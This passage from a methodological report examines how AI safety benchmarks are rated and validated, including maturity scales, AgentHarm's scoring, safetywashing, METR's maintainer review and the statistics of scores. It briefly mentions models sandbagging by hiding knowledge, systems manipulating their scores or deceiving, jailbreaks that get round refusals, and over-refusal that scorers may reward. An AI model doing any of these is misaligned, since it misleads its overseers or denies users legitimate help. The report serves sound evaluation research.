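Standards rise in stages too. At level 1, Lavin and colleagues accept "hacky" code and discourage full test coverage, because the aim is to run experiments quickly. The code as a whole must still be organised and maintainable. By level 6 it must be fit for users and have comprehensive tests. A checklist that applied the level 6 standard at level 1 would penalise a young project for sensible choices.

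Two of their rules would carry over well to benchmarks. First, a system has the level of its least mature part. If a benchmark has carefully reviewed prompts and a well-tested harness but nobody has compared its scorer with human markers, the benchmark would stay at the scorer's level. Second, a team may return to an earlier level when it learns something new, and Lavin and colleagues treat such returns as a normal part of development.

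### Kwa's Benchmark Readiness Level

Thomas Kwa, an engineer at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a version for AI safety in a forum post, *Benchmark Readiness Level*. His definitions, slightly condensed, are below.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has explained in theory why a property matters for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe |
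| 2 | Someone has defined the property in measurable terms, for today's leading systems and for superintelligent ones |
| 3 | Researchers have observed the behavior in artificial settings, and their first measurements may have large flaws |
| 4 | A benchmark exists, but may test different core skills from the intended ones |
| 5 | The benchmark measures roughly the right thing, has a range beyond human performance, and has documented, reproducible methods |
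| 6 | The benchmark is highly valid, covers every sub-capability, has a range far beyond human performance and runs on many leading models; people have tried to find flaws in its validity, and the code is portable |
| 7 | Researchers have checked it extensively against downstream properties and made reasonable attempts to detect systems that manipulate their scores |
| 8 | (left blank) |
| 9 | The benchmark is highly valid in the real world and accurate even for superintelligent systems that may be deceptive |

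Kwa applies the scale to properties, so a level describes how well anyone can currently measure a property. He puts "adversarial competence" at level 1, and misaligned goals and the speedup that AI gives to AI research at level 2. Offensive hacking is at level 4, measured with CyBench, a set of hacking exercises. Software ability is at level 5, measured with an extended version of HCAST, a set of software tasks. Knowledge is at level 7, measured with MMLU plus fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that can reveal whether a model was hiding knowledge it already had.

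The MMLU example doesn't fit the scale. MMLU with fine-tuning may meet the requirement added at level 7, but it fails the level 5 requirement of a range beyond human performance. A multiple-choice exam on which the best models score above 90% has very little room for that. Kwa presumably meant the examples as rough illustrations. He offers the scale as a draft and ends by asking "Is this doomed? Am I missing anything important?"

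A benchmark could reach level 9 on Kwa's scale with nobody responsible for fixing it, whereas NASA requires continuing support for software at that level. The scale also doesn't require independent use. Level 6 requires a benchmark to be "run on many frontier models", but a single laboratory could do all the runs. And because level 6 combines at least six requirements, a benchmark that lacks only portable code would be rated level 5, the same as one with serious doubts about its validity.

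### Grading a whole field of testing

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, by Avinash Agarwal and Vridhi Jain of India's Unique Identification Authority, contains a Benchmark Maturity Index for whole fields such as coding or cybersecurity. The index covers capability testing only and explicitly leaves out model safety. Agarwal and Jain give each field 0 to 2 points on four dimensions:

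- **Standardization:** whether developers share a common benchmark. Two points require at least three of the four leading models in the sample to report a score on the same one.
- **Participation:** how many of those four models have a published score on any benchmark in the field.
- **Independent verification:** whether anyone other than the developers has published scores.
- **National coverage:** whether Indian models have published scores.

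They add the points and translate the total into a band from "Very Low" to "Very High". General-purpose AI gets 7 out of 8, coding 6 and AI agents 5. Cybersecurity, vision, video and scientific research each get 2. (Indian languages have no global benchmark for comparison, so Agarwal and Jain score that field on three dimensions.)

The index measures how many developers publish results and who checks them. It has no dimension for validity or maintenance. Standardization and participation overlap heavily. AI agents get full marks on both because three of the four leading models have a reported score on one benchmark, BrowseComp, and the field is rated "Moderate" without any independent verification. Conversely, Agarwal and Jain acknowledge that few developers may report results on a mature benchmark.

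The authors did all the scoring themselves, and they call the index exploratory. They haven't tested whether other raters would agree, whether different weights would change the bands, or whether the scores predict anything outside the index. The weights do affect how coding and AI agents compare. The full index puts coding in the "High" band and agents in "Moderate", but the two tie at 4 out of 6 without national coverage, which a buyer outside India might reasonably drop.

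### Scores for scientific benchmarks

MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, also has a working group that rates benchmarks for machine learning in science. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (Hawks, von Laszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes six categories, each worth up to 5 points: software environment, problem specification, dataset, performance metrics, reference solution and documentation. In most categories, reviewers check five statements, such as "The code does not require any modifications to run", and award a point for each one that is true. The group endorses benchmarks with an average score of at least 4.5.

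The average of 4.5 needed for endorsement equals 27 points out of 30. A benchmark could lose the other three points in one category and still be endorsed, for example with a dataset score of 2 out of 5. The endorsement is therefore a pass mark on total points, although it looks like a level.

The published averages show what the criteria reward. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a 2018 set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles, gets 4.83. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, gets 2.50, probably in part because its developers keep most of the problems private. This ranking would help someone who needs a benchmark that runs without trouble, but it could badly mislead someone choosing a test for today's strongest models. MMLU and GPQA tie at 3.83, although GPQA scored twice as high as MMLU on BetterBench.

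The working group reviews submissions, and Hawks and colleagues describe no test of whether two reviewers would award the same points. Four of the seven entries with a perfect 5.00 come from the working group's own benchmarks, and Gregor von Laszewski and Geoffrey Fox co-wrote both the rating paper and the paper that introduced those benchmarks. An outside reviewer should confirm these scores, though they may well be deserved, since the group probably built the benchmarks to fit its own idea of a good one. *MLCommons Science Working Group AI Benchmarks Collection* (von Laszewski, Hawks and colleagues, 2025) directs readers to a public repository where outsiders can propose corrections.

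An earlier rubric from Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory, shows how much the rating procedure matters. In the student project *Classifying and rating AI benchmarks*, Shiraishi took five criteria from the same team and wrote a scale from 0 to 10 for each. Shiraishi considered rating more than 60 benchmarks by hand tedious and highly subjective, so used a language model to give the first scores. Shiraishi then checked the scores by hand, starting with the highest, and found most too generous. This was especially true for reproducibility, where many highly rated benchmarks didn't provide enough information to reproduce the results.

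Checking from the top is a good way to catch scores that are too high, but it is much less likely to catch a good benchmark that the model rated too low. Shiraishi doesn't report how often a second person's scores would match the corrected ones. The wording of the scale also leaves plenty of room for disagreement, since a reviewer has to distinguish a "slight lack of clarity" from information that is "unclear or missing". The yes-or-no statements in the later MLCommons version should be easier to apply consistently.

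### Grading what a team has measured

Two Meta researchers, Zhang and Kanayet, use "maturity" in yet another sense in *GenAI Evaluation Maturity Framework (GEMF) to assess and improve GenAI Evaluations*. They grade an evaluation of generative AI on eight properties of its prompts and five properties of its labels, the judgements of how good each answer is. The prompt properties include how well the prompts represent real use, how difficult they are, and whether the team replaces them often enough. The label properties include accuracy, consistency and the quality of the instructions to markers. The resulting report card gives each property its own maturity level.

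The levels, which have names such as "unmeasured" and "partially measured", record whether anyone has examined a property, not whether it is satisfactory. A team could measure the accuracy of its labels, find that a fifth of them are wrong and still deserve a high level. The framework is therefore good for finding gaps in the evidence, but a rater would need a second column to record what the evidence shows.

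Zhang and Kanayet ask teams to start by stating the goal of the evaluation, the scenario and the product. They expect teams to settle construct validity at this stage and don't grade it separately, though they recommend some validity checks for labels that have no agreed correct answer. A team can apply the framework to its own evaluation, and Zhang and Kanayet report no comparison between raters. They were still working on standard metrics and tools to automate the assessment.

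### A ladder for products

MLCommons' *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder* has a very similar name but rates AI agents that people can buy, not benchmarks. It rates them on one task at a time, such as booking flights. After a preliminary research stage, tests check whether a product can do the task ("capable") and whether it stays within the task ("bounded"). The next tests cover confidential information, obedience to the user and unusual circumstances, then resistance to attack, and finally consistent, helpful behavior. A product that does poorly at one level is "not eligible" for the next. In an illustrative table of invented products, an agent called InventoryAI scores 54% on "capable" and does not advance.

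A buyer can't tell from an agent's "level 2 maturity" rating how well anyone has validated the tests behind that level, because the rating describes only the agent.

The order of the levels partly reflects cost. MLCommons wants to develop expensive benchmarks only for tasks where agents already do well in research tests. That is a sensible use of money, but it leaves a gap in safety testing. An agent that often books the wrong flight can still leak a passenger's passport number. If an airline already uses that agent, someone should test it for leaks even if it scores poorly on "capable".

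### Benchmarks don't mature in a fixed order

Some steps in developing a benchmark have to happen in order. Developers need a scorer before they can compare it with human markers, and they need to define willingness to help with crime before they can collect evidence that a test measures it. Validation also usually needs results from a range of models, so Kwa has some reason to ask for runs on many models at level 6 and for extensive validity checks only at level 7.

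Use by other organisations has no such fixed place on the scale, because a benchmark can become popular long before anyone examines it thoroughly. This happened with the safety benchmark AdvBench and with a suite of well-known capability benchmarks that includes MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K. Zhang and Kanayet applied their framework to the suite and put most of it between "unmeasured" and "partially measured". The difficulty of the questions was unmeasured, and researchers had found errors in MMLU's labels years after developers began to report scores on it.

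Maintenance doesn't have a fixed place in the order of levels either. A consortium may appoint a steward before it has written any prompts, while a university group may validate its benchmark thoroughly, see three companies adopt it and then dissolve when its grant ends. On NASA's scale, a successful flight is a permanent fact about an instrument, but a benchmark's evidence can go out of date even if the benchmark stays the same, because the systems it tests keep changing.

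A benchmark's level is the number of criteria it meets before its first failure, so the order of the criteria can move a benchmark from first place to last. The three benchmarks below are invented, and each meets three of the four criteria. In one column, the order is validation, stable scoring, outside use and maintenance, and in the other it is maintenance, stable scoring, validation and outside use.

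| Benchmark | Validated | Stable scoring | Used by others | Maintained | Total | Level, validation first | Level, maintenance first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular but unvalidated | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Validated but abandoned | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Good but little known | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The total hides the differences between the three benchmarks. Levels show differences, but which benchmark ranks last depends on the order the scale's designer chose. Putting validation first is easier to defend, because good maintenance doesn't fix a benchmark that tests the wrong thing. Even then, someone who sees only "level 0" can't tell the popular benchmark from one that fails every criterion.

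### A single level or a profile

The alternative is a profile, which gives a separate grade for each criterion. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) says the MLCommons science collection displays its ratings on a radar chart, with one axis per category. Hawks and colleagues plan to ask visitors how much each category matters to them and to suggest benchmarks based on their answers. A hardware company and a climate scientist could then use the same grades to choose different tests.

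Profiles are harder to use in a contract, tender or purchasing rule than a requirement such as "Level 3 or above", and busy readers will probably average a profile's axes into one score anyway. Some older standards combine profiles and levels. Under ISO/IEC 33020, an international standard for assessing how organisations carry out their processes, assessors rate several attributes of a process, assemble the ratings into a profile and derive a level from it.

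That example comes from *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which reviews older maturity models and presents its own. The new model grades released versions of AI agents, but two of its features would suit benchmarks. Each of 40 capabilities gets a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate grade for the strength of the evidence, from documentation alone to independent testing. A release can't rise above level 2 unless runs of the agent have demonstrated its safety behaviors, however good its documentation is. If the assessors haven't seen the files they need, they report the level as undetermined and give a range, as happened for 12 of the 30 agents in the first trial.

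Naik and colleagues also tested how repeatable their levels were. None of the benchmark scales above comes with such a test. When the language models acting as judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same, but when the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. The choice of evidence therefore affected the levels far more than the judges' inconsistency did, so a benchmark rating should come with a list of the evidence that the raters examined. Naik and colleagues haven't yet validated their levels, and judges from one family of models may agree with one another more than people would.

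None of the benchmark schemes described here grades validation, shared use and stewardship together:

| Scheme | Validation | Use by several organisations | Stewardship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark Readiness Level | Central from level 5 upwards | Runs on many models, possibly all by one laboratory | Not graded |
| Benchmark Maturity Index | Not graded | Published scores from developers and independent testers | Not graded |
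| MLCommons science criteria and Fermilab rubric | Only whether the metrics capture performance | Not graded | Not graded, apart from good data management |
| GenAI Evaluation Maturity Framework | Fit of prompts to real use; accuracy of labels | Not graded | Only whether the team refreshes its prompts |

A rater can fill these gaps by publishing a profile and deriving a level from it for each use. Each level would require a minimum grade on every criterion that matters to the decision, as with BenchRisk's dimensions, and the rater could also require a minimum strength of evidence. The abandoned benchmark above could then qualify for a company's single private test next week but not for a regulator's plan to compare chatbots every year for five years, and both could see why in the same profile.

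## Validation: evidence that a benchmark measures the safety property it names

How much evidence a benchmark needs for a good validation grade depends on what people want to conclude from its scores. AgentHarm is a benchmark of harmful compliance, meaning an AI agent's willingness to carry out harmful requests. Each task takes several steps, and a scorer that relies partly on a language model checks the attempt against a list of criteria. The agent's harm score is the average share of the criteria it meets. Suppose a firm is choosing a model for an office assistant that can send emails and make payments, and is considering using AgentHarm to rule out models that would help an employee commit fraud.

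### Four kinds of evidence for one test

The firm needs separate studies to find out whether the tasks cover the relevant harms, whether people would mark the attempts the same way the scorer does, whether the scores agree with other tests, and whether the scores predict what agents do at work.

To check coverage, the firm could ask fraud investigators who haven't seen the benchmark to list the ways an employee might misuse an office assistant, then count how many appear among the tasks. Gaps are likely, because AgentHarm's public test set has only 44 basic tasks across eight categories of harm, an average of five or six per category. The scoring rule also needs checking. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an exploratory study by independent researchers, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that AgentHarm's score counts a failed attempt as safe, so an agent that tries to commit fraud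 and fails can look like one that refuses. In their comparison of 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score. The firm couldn't tell from that score alone whether the model refused the tasks or failed at them, but it could check because the scorer records refusals separately.

Agreement on labels is easier to study. At least two people label each attempt in a random sample without seeing the scorer's label, and researchers then report how often the scorer misses harm and how often it raises a false alarm. Yu and colleagues describe such a check for AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. Its developers compared their language-model judge with human labelers and got a kappa of 0.86. That is high agreement, but kappa doesn't measure whether the prompts are the right ones.

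Even perfect marks can add up to a misleading score. In R-Judge, another agent-safety benchmark, a model reads records of agents' actions and decides which are unsafe. The headline metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, so

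$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

With $\pi = 0.527$ this gives 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A validation study should therefore also score a few trivial strategies. On a test of harmful compliance, the obvious one is to refuse everything, which earns a perfect score even though an assistant that did this would be useless.

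For the relation to other measures, researchers run many models on several tests and compare the rankings. The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Psychologists expect a valid test to correlate strongly with other tests of the same construct (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of different constructs (discriminant validity).

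AgentHarm does fairly well on convergence. Wang and colleagues compared it with prompts from StrongREJECT, a test of harmful requests, which they wrapped in three published jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a refusal). Across 19 models, the correlation was 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge, but the 95% interval, from resampling the models' developers, runs from 0.17 to 0.97. The analysis leaves out two models that couldn't complete the AgentHarm tasks, and if both had scored as very safe, the interval would include zero. AgentHarm's correlation with a test of whether models blackmail people or leak documents in fictional scenarios was only 0.13, so the firm shouldn't read AgentHarm as a measure of safety in general.

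Correlations between benchmarks can mislead when they are based on only a few models. Wang and colleagues initially found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and one of R-Judge's metrics across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. The correlation was 0.02 when they had results for 18 models.

A shared format can also produce agreement. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). For instance, a multiple-choice refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests, not with refusal tests scored by a language model. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both use language models from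 the same developer as graders, so some of the 0.72 may reflect the shared grading method. A comparison with a test in a different format would be more convincing.

Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagree. For refusal, bias and unsafe content detection, many correlations between pairs of benchmarks were near zero or negative. A word like "bias" may cover several properties that needn't go together, so they don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Still, someone who swaps one bias benchmark for another can't assume that models will rank the same.

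Evidence that a benchmark predicts behavior in deployment is the hardest to get. Researchers would record several models' scores before release, state what they expect, and then have trained people count cases of harmful compliance in a sample of real sessions. If one session in 10,000 involves harmful compliance, reviewing 10,000 sessions will turn up about one case, too few to tell two models apart. Reviewers would need either hundreds of thousands of sessions or a filter that picks out the suspicious ones, plus a check on what the filter misses. Wang and colleagues state that none of their outside measures estimates harm in deployment.

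### What 210 safety benchmarks leave out

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks to see how often developers deal with these problems. They searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and AI ethics conferences, along with preprints, for papers that mention a benchmark and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "adversarial". They read the abstracts and kept papers in English that introduce a safety benchmark. Two authors tested the coding scheme on ten items and discussed their differences. Each author then coded a share of the benchmarks, and a second author checked each assignment. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 added no new patterns, and the team continued to 210 to make sure.

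| Shortfall | Benchmarks | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Test only fixed, pre-defined data | 186 | 89% |
| Don't distinguish levels of severity | 174 | 83% |
| Test only known risks with known triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Rely mainly or entirely on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Use isolated exchanges with no follow-up | 143 | 68% |
| Don't specify which risks they cover | 138 | 66% |
| Don't base definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 131 | 62% |

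Of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of severity, only 14 give a principled reason for the levels. Almost all the developers (94%) acknowledge some uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer.

Some of these shortfalls are more serious than others. Fixed data lets a second tester repeat a benchmark, so the 89% is a problem mainly where developers don't also document sources of random variation. Single exchanges are enough to test responses to a question like "How do I make a bomb?" but not to test for manipulation that builds up over an hour. The missing definitions are the most serious problem for validation, because nobody can check whether a test covers a construct that its developers haven't described.

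Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as indicative trends. This is sensible because they stopped sampling once they found no new patterns, and a sample chosen that way may not be representative. In describing their coding, they also give no figure for how often coders agreed, although their checklist asks benchmark developers to report one.

### From a score to expected harm

A refusal rate doesn't tell a company how often its users will actually receive harmful answers, because that also depends on how often they ask for them. Yu and colleagues estimate this with

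$$\text{harmful answers per query} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

where prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. They take prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations. On AIR 2024, Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of requests about violence and extremism, which look like similar results. But sexual content makes up 5.93% of real queries and violence and extremism only 0.79%. The estimates are therefore $0.194 \times 0.0593 \approx 0.0115$ and $0.152 \times 0.0079 \approx 0.0012$, or about 115 and 12 harmful answers in 10,000 queries.

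This calculation assumes that the chatbot fails as often on real requests as on the benchmark's prompts in the same category. That is doubtful because developers write benchmark prompts to be clear violations, while many real requests are milder or vaguer. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that WildChat's users are not a representative sample. A company can probably still use the tenfold difference to decide where to look first, but the absolute numbers are unreliable.

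They go a step further and translate a failure rate into money. In their example, a platform with about 3.65 million queries a year runs GPT-4 Turbo, which broke copyright in 0.6% of jailbreak attempts on a benchmark called HarmBench. About 1% of real queries contain a jailbreak, about 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit, and a typical award is $31,591. The product is roughly

$$0.006 \times 0.01 \times 0.002 \times 3{,}650{,}000 \times \$31{,}591 \approx \$14{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

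Yu and colleagues round this to the order of $10,000 and present it as an illustration. The 1% figure makes the estimate too high because it covers all jailbreaks, most of which presumably have nothing to do with copyright. The damages figure probably makes the estimate too low because it is the mean on a logarithmic scale, which is well below the ordinary average when a few awards are enormous. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, and using it raises the estimate to roughly $180,000. The method is useful because it requires people to write down each assumption, so others can find such errors.

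The same approach can also produce scores that reflect a model's popularity as well as its safety. In a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers, Yu and colleagues found that gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 gave inadequate answers at the same rate, 12.5%, in scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because Yu and colleagues assumed that its platform had a 59% share of use, compared with 3% for claude-sonnet-5's. A regulator needs the burden estimate to decide which company to inspect first, but the failure rate is more relevant to a school choosing a chatbot.

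### Safetywashing and general capability

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. If so, a developer could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. The finding soon became a standard criticism. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a European Commission review of about 110 critiques, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues cite it as a further reason to question benchmarks' validity.

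Later work supports the finding for some constructs and not for others. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. They then tested whether each benchmark's rankings were closer to those of its own group or another group. The rankings from BBQ's accuracy score, which developers report as a measure of social bias, were closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks.

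BBQ's accuracy score can reflect poor reasoning as well as bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues note that this accuracy score is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, so buyers may be getting a reasoning score labelled as a bias score.

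Greater capability can also lower a safety score. In a fairness test from the DecodingTrust suite, models predict from personal details whether someone earns more than $50,000, and score worse if their predictions differ between racial groups or between men and women. A model that reflects real inequality more accurately may produce larger differences and so get a worse score. The evidence of validity is stronger for OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests. Its rankings were much closer to those of other tests of excessive refusal than to those of any capability group.

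Harmful compliance looks only weakly linked to general knowledge. Wang and colleagues combined MMLU and GPQA into a measure of general knowledge and found that its correlation with safety under jailbreaks was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. They also found that the result can depend on the metric and the choice of models. R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU across 20 models. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly passes, had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU across the same 20 models, but 0.85 across the first nine they tested.

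A strong correlation with capability does weaken convergent evidence. Two safety tests $A$ and $B$ may agree only because both depend on capability $C$, and a standard formula removes that part:

$$\rho_{AB\cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{AB} - \rho_{AC}\,\rho_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AC}^2)(1-\rho_{BC}^2)}}$$

Suppose two tests correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.7 each with capability. Adjusting for capability lowers the correlation between the tests to $(0.6 - 0.49)/0.51 \approx 0.22$, which removes most of their apparent agreement. Wang and colleagues made a similar adjustment before calculating the 0.72 for AgentHarm.

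A correlation between safety scores and general capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid. A chatbot may have to understand a request to see that it is dangerous, so more capable models could be safer. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is valid either, since random scores would have a correlation near zero with capability. A ranking also doesn't show how safe a model is, because the safest of 20 models may still help with most crimes.

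The finding matters most for claims about progress. A laboratory that credits a higher safety score to its new safety training should compare the same model before and after the training, or compare models of similar capability. A buyer who only wants the safer of two products has less reason to care why it is safer, if there is other evidence that the test measures safety.

### Checking a score against practice

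METR's study of SWE-bench Verified, a capability benchmark for programming, is a good model for checking a score against practice. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from real problems in open-source software, and an automatic grader accepts a fix if the code then passes a set of tests. In the study, published in March 2026, METR examined whether the software's maintainers would also accept those fixes.

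METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models and decide whether they would merge each one. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written the code. METR also included 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. To account for this inconsistency, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% of its fixes accepted would therefore have an adjusted rate of 50%.

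After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate (standard error 2.7 points). The maintainers would not have merged about half of the fixes that passed the tests, because they had poor style, broke other code or didn't solve the problem. METR also had the maintainers review 31 fixes that the grader had failed, covering 27 problems. The grader had rejected a valid fix for only one of those problems, so nearly all its errors favoured the models.

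The models had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human programmers, so METR doesn't conclude that they were incapable of better work. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers didn't have their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may well differ for current systems.

A safety counterpart for AgentHarm would start with attempts that the scorer marked as harmless. Professional misuse investigators would review them as if they came from real accounts, without knowing which model was involved, and decide whether to record an incident. The researchers would mix in real sessions that other investigators had already cleared. If the reviewing investigators cleared 80% of those sessions and 60% of the attempts that the scorer had passed, the adjusted rate would be 75% (60/80), and the scorer would be missing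 something that professionals consider harmful. The investigators should also review a sample of the attempts that the scorer failed, because a scorer with many false alarms gives better scores to models that refuse too much.

Like METR's study, such a study would test the scorer but not the choice of tasks. The tasks need a separate comparison with real sessions. Safety researchers also have a harder job than METR did, because a maintainer can see the whole fix, but an investigator reading a session can't see whether anyone lost money afterwards. Confirmed fraud reports would provide some of that information, though victims don't report every fraud.

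### Two views of disagreement between raters

All these checks rely on human judgement, and people often disagree about harm. Benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* took two views of this disagreement.

Some developers see low agreement between experts as an error to reduce. In their view, if two experts mark the same answer differently, at least one of the marks is wrong or the instructions are too vague, and a score based on such marks can't be trusted. One developer called reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity, and said that even well-known image benchmarks, where the right answer is much easier to establish, have serious reliability problems. Another, who had built a mental-health benchmark, found that clinicians struggled to agree on what counts as harm, so he organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of marking until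 agreement was good enough.

Others see disagreement as information. One developer pointed out that people in different parts of the world have different stereotypes in mind, and argued that a benchmark should cover the whole range of views. Yu and colleagues agree, citing research in which men rated the same answers as less toxic than women did. They warn that a majority vote can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm.

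Both views can be right about the same set of marks. A fairly simple way to tell how much of the disagreement is error and how much is real is to give raters some of the same answers again a few weeks later. If raters contradict their own earlier marks, the disagreement is at least partly error. If they repeat their marks, and the differences between raters follow experience or background, the disagreement is probably real. Without this check, a developer could call careless rating pluralism or use group discussions to train raters out of a real dispute.

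Asking reviewers for a graded rating also helps, because it shows how much they disagree. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes that their projects had already accepted, but they rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so the disagreement was mostly over small remaining changes.

The raters' task also matters. AILuminate's raters apply a written standard, so if two of them disagree about whether an answer enables violent crime, the likely cause is a mistake or unclear wording. Raters judging whether an answer is offensive have no such standard, and there is less reason to expect one right answer. People can still dispute a written standard, however, because someone had to choose whose view of harm it reflects.

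Developers who keep each rater's scores can show how much disagreement between raters changes a benchmark's results. Suppose all groups of raters judge 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers harmful, and only one group judges another 30 harmful. The failure rate is 2% if all groups must agree and 5% by that group's judgement. A company whose customers mostly belong to that group should use the 5% figure, but it can do so only if the developers haven't reduced the scores to a majority vote.

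### The least that should count as "validated"

A rater should use the word only for a named version and use, and only if the benchmark has at least the following evidence.

1. **Coverage.** The developers have published a definition of the construct that includes what it leaves out. People who know the harm, and had no part in building the benchmark, have compared the definition with the items and the scoring rule.
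2. **Labels.** At least two people have marked a random sample of answers without seeing the scorer's verdicts. The results include the scorer's errors in both directions and how far the people agreed with one another.
3. **Other measures.** The scores agree with another test of the same construct, preferably in a different format, after adjustment for capability. Trivial strategies such as refusing everything don't come out on top once the benchmark is read with its companion tests.
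4. **Practice.** At least one study has compared the scores with real behavior, or with the decisions of people who deal with the harm in their work.

About 20 models from several developers seems a reasonable minimum for the comparison with other measures, since AgentHarm's correlation still had a very wide interval with 19. The requirement to check scores against behaviour in practice will exclude many benchmarks, because academic developers rarely have access to real sessions. The requirement is still worth keeping, since a buyer who reads "validated" will assume that someone has done this check. A benchmark that meets only the other three requirements should be described more modestly, for example as "consistent with other tests of harmful compliance". Wang and colleagues' results would support roughly that description of AgentHarm, if studies also showed that its coverage and labels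 were sound.

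## Stable scoring: when two results can be compared

A benchmark that measures the right thing can still give the same system different scores. Suppose a laboratory gives a chatbot 1,000 prompts in March and finds that 2.8% of the answers violate its safety standard. In September the figure is 4.7%. The chatbot may have become less safe, but the increase could also come from the choice of prompts, chance variation in the replies, the harness, the scorer or a new version of the item set.

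### Sampling of items

The 1,000 prompts are a sample of everything people might ask. If a chatbot violates the standard on a share $p$ of $n$ independent prompts, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 1,000 prompts and a violation rate of 3%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97/1000} \approx 0.0054$, or 0.54 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the result is 3% plus or minus 1.1 points. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts in each hazard category, so a category score of 3% has at least this much uncertainty.

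When two scores come from separate samples, the squared standard error of their difference is the sum of their squared standard errors. For scores of 2.8% and 4.7%, this gives a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The chatbot's score rose by 1.9 points, so chance in the choice of prompts could explain the rise but is unlikely to.

Comparisons are more precise if both systems answer the same prompts. Suppose one chatbot gives 30 violating answers in 1,000 and another gives 40. If they answered separate sets of prompts, the margin of error on the difference is 1.6 percentage points, so a difference of 1 point could easily be noise. If they answered the same prompts and both failed on 25 of them, the first chatbot failed alone on 5 prompts and the second failed alone on 15. The margin of error is then about 0.9 points, and the difference is probably real. A laboratory can do this calculation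 without revealing any prompts.

The simple formula understates the error when prompts resemble one another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the standard error and the number of questions beside each score. It shows that on some popular benchmarks the correct standard error is more than three times the simple one because the questions come in related groups. Safety prompts often come in such groups too. MLCommons, for example, let its suppliers write some prompts as variants of a common seed. If 1,000 prompts consisted of 100 seeds with ten variants each, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ times as large, and the margin would grow from 1.1 points to 2.5.

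The formula also works badly for very rare violations. A chatbot that gives 12 violating answers in 12,000 just qualifies for AILuminate's "Excellent" grade, but an exact calculation puts its underlying rate between about 0.05% and 0.17%. With a second sample of prompts, the same chatbot could easily miss the grade.

### Repeated runs

A second run with the same prompts doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of prompts. It shows only how much the chatbot's own randomness matters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* separates the two by splitting each question's score into an average $x_i$, which the system would reach over many attempts, and random variation around it. With $K$ attempts at each of $n$ independent prompts,

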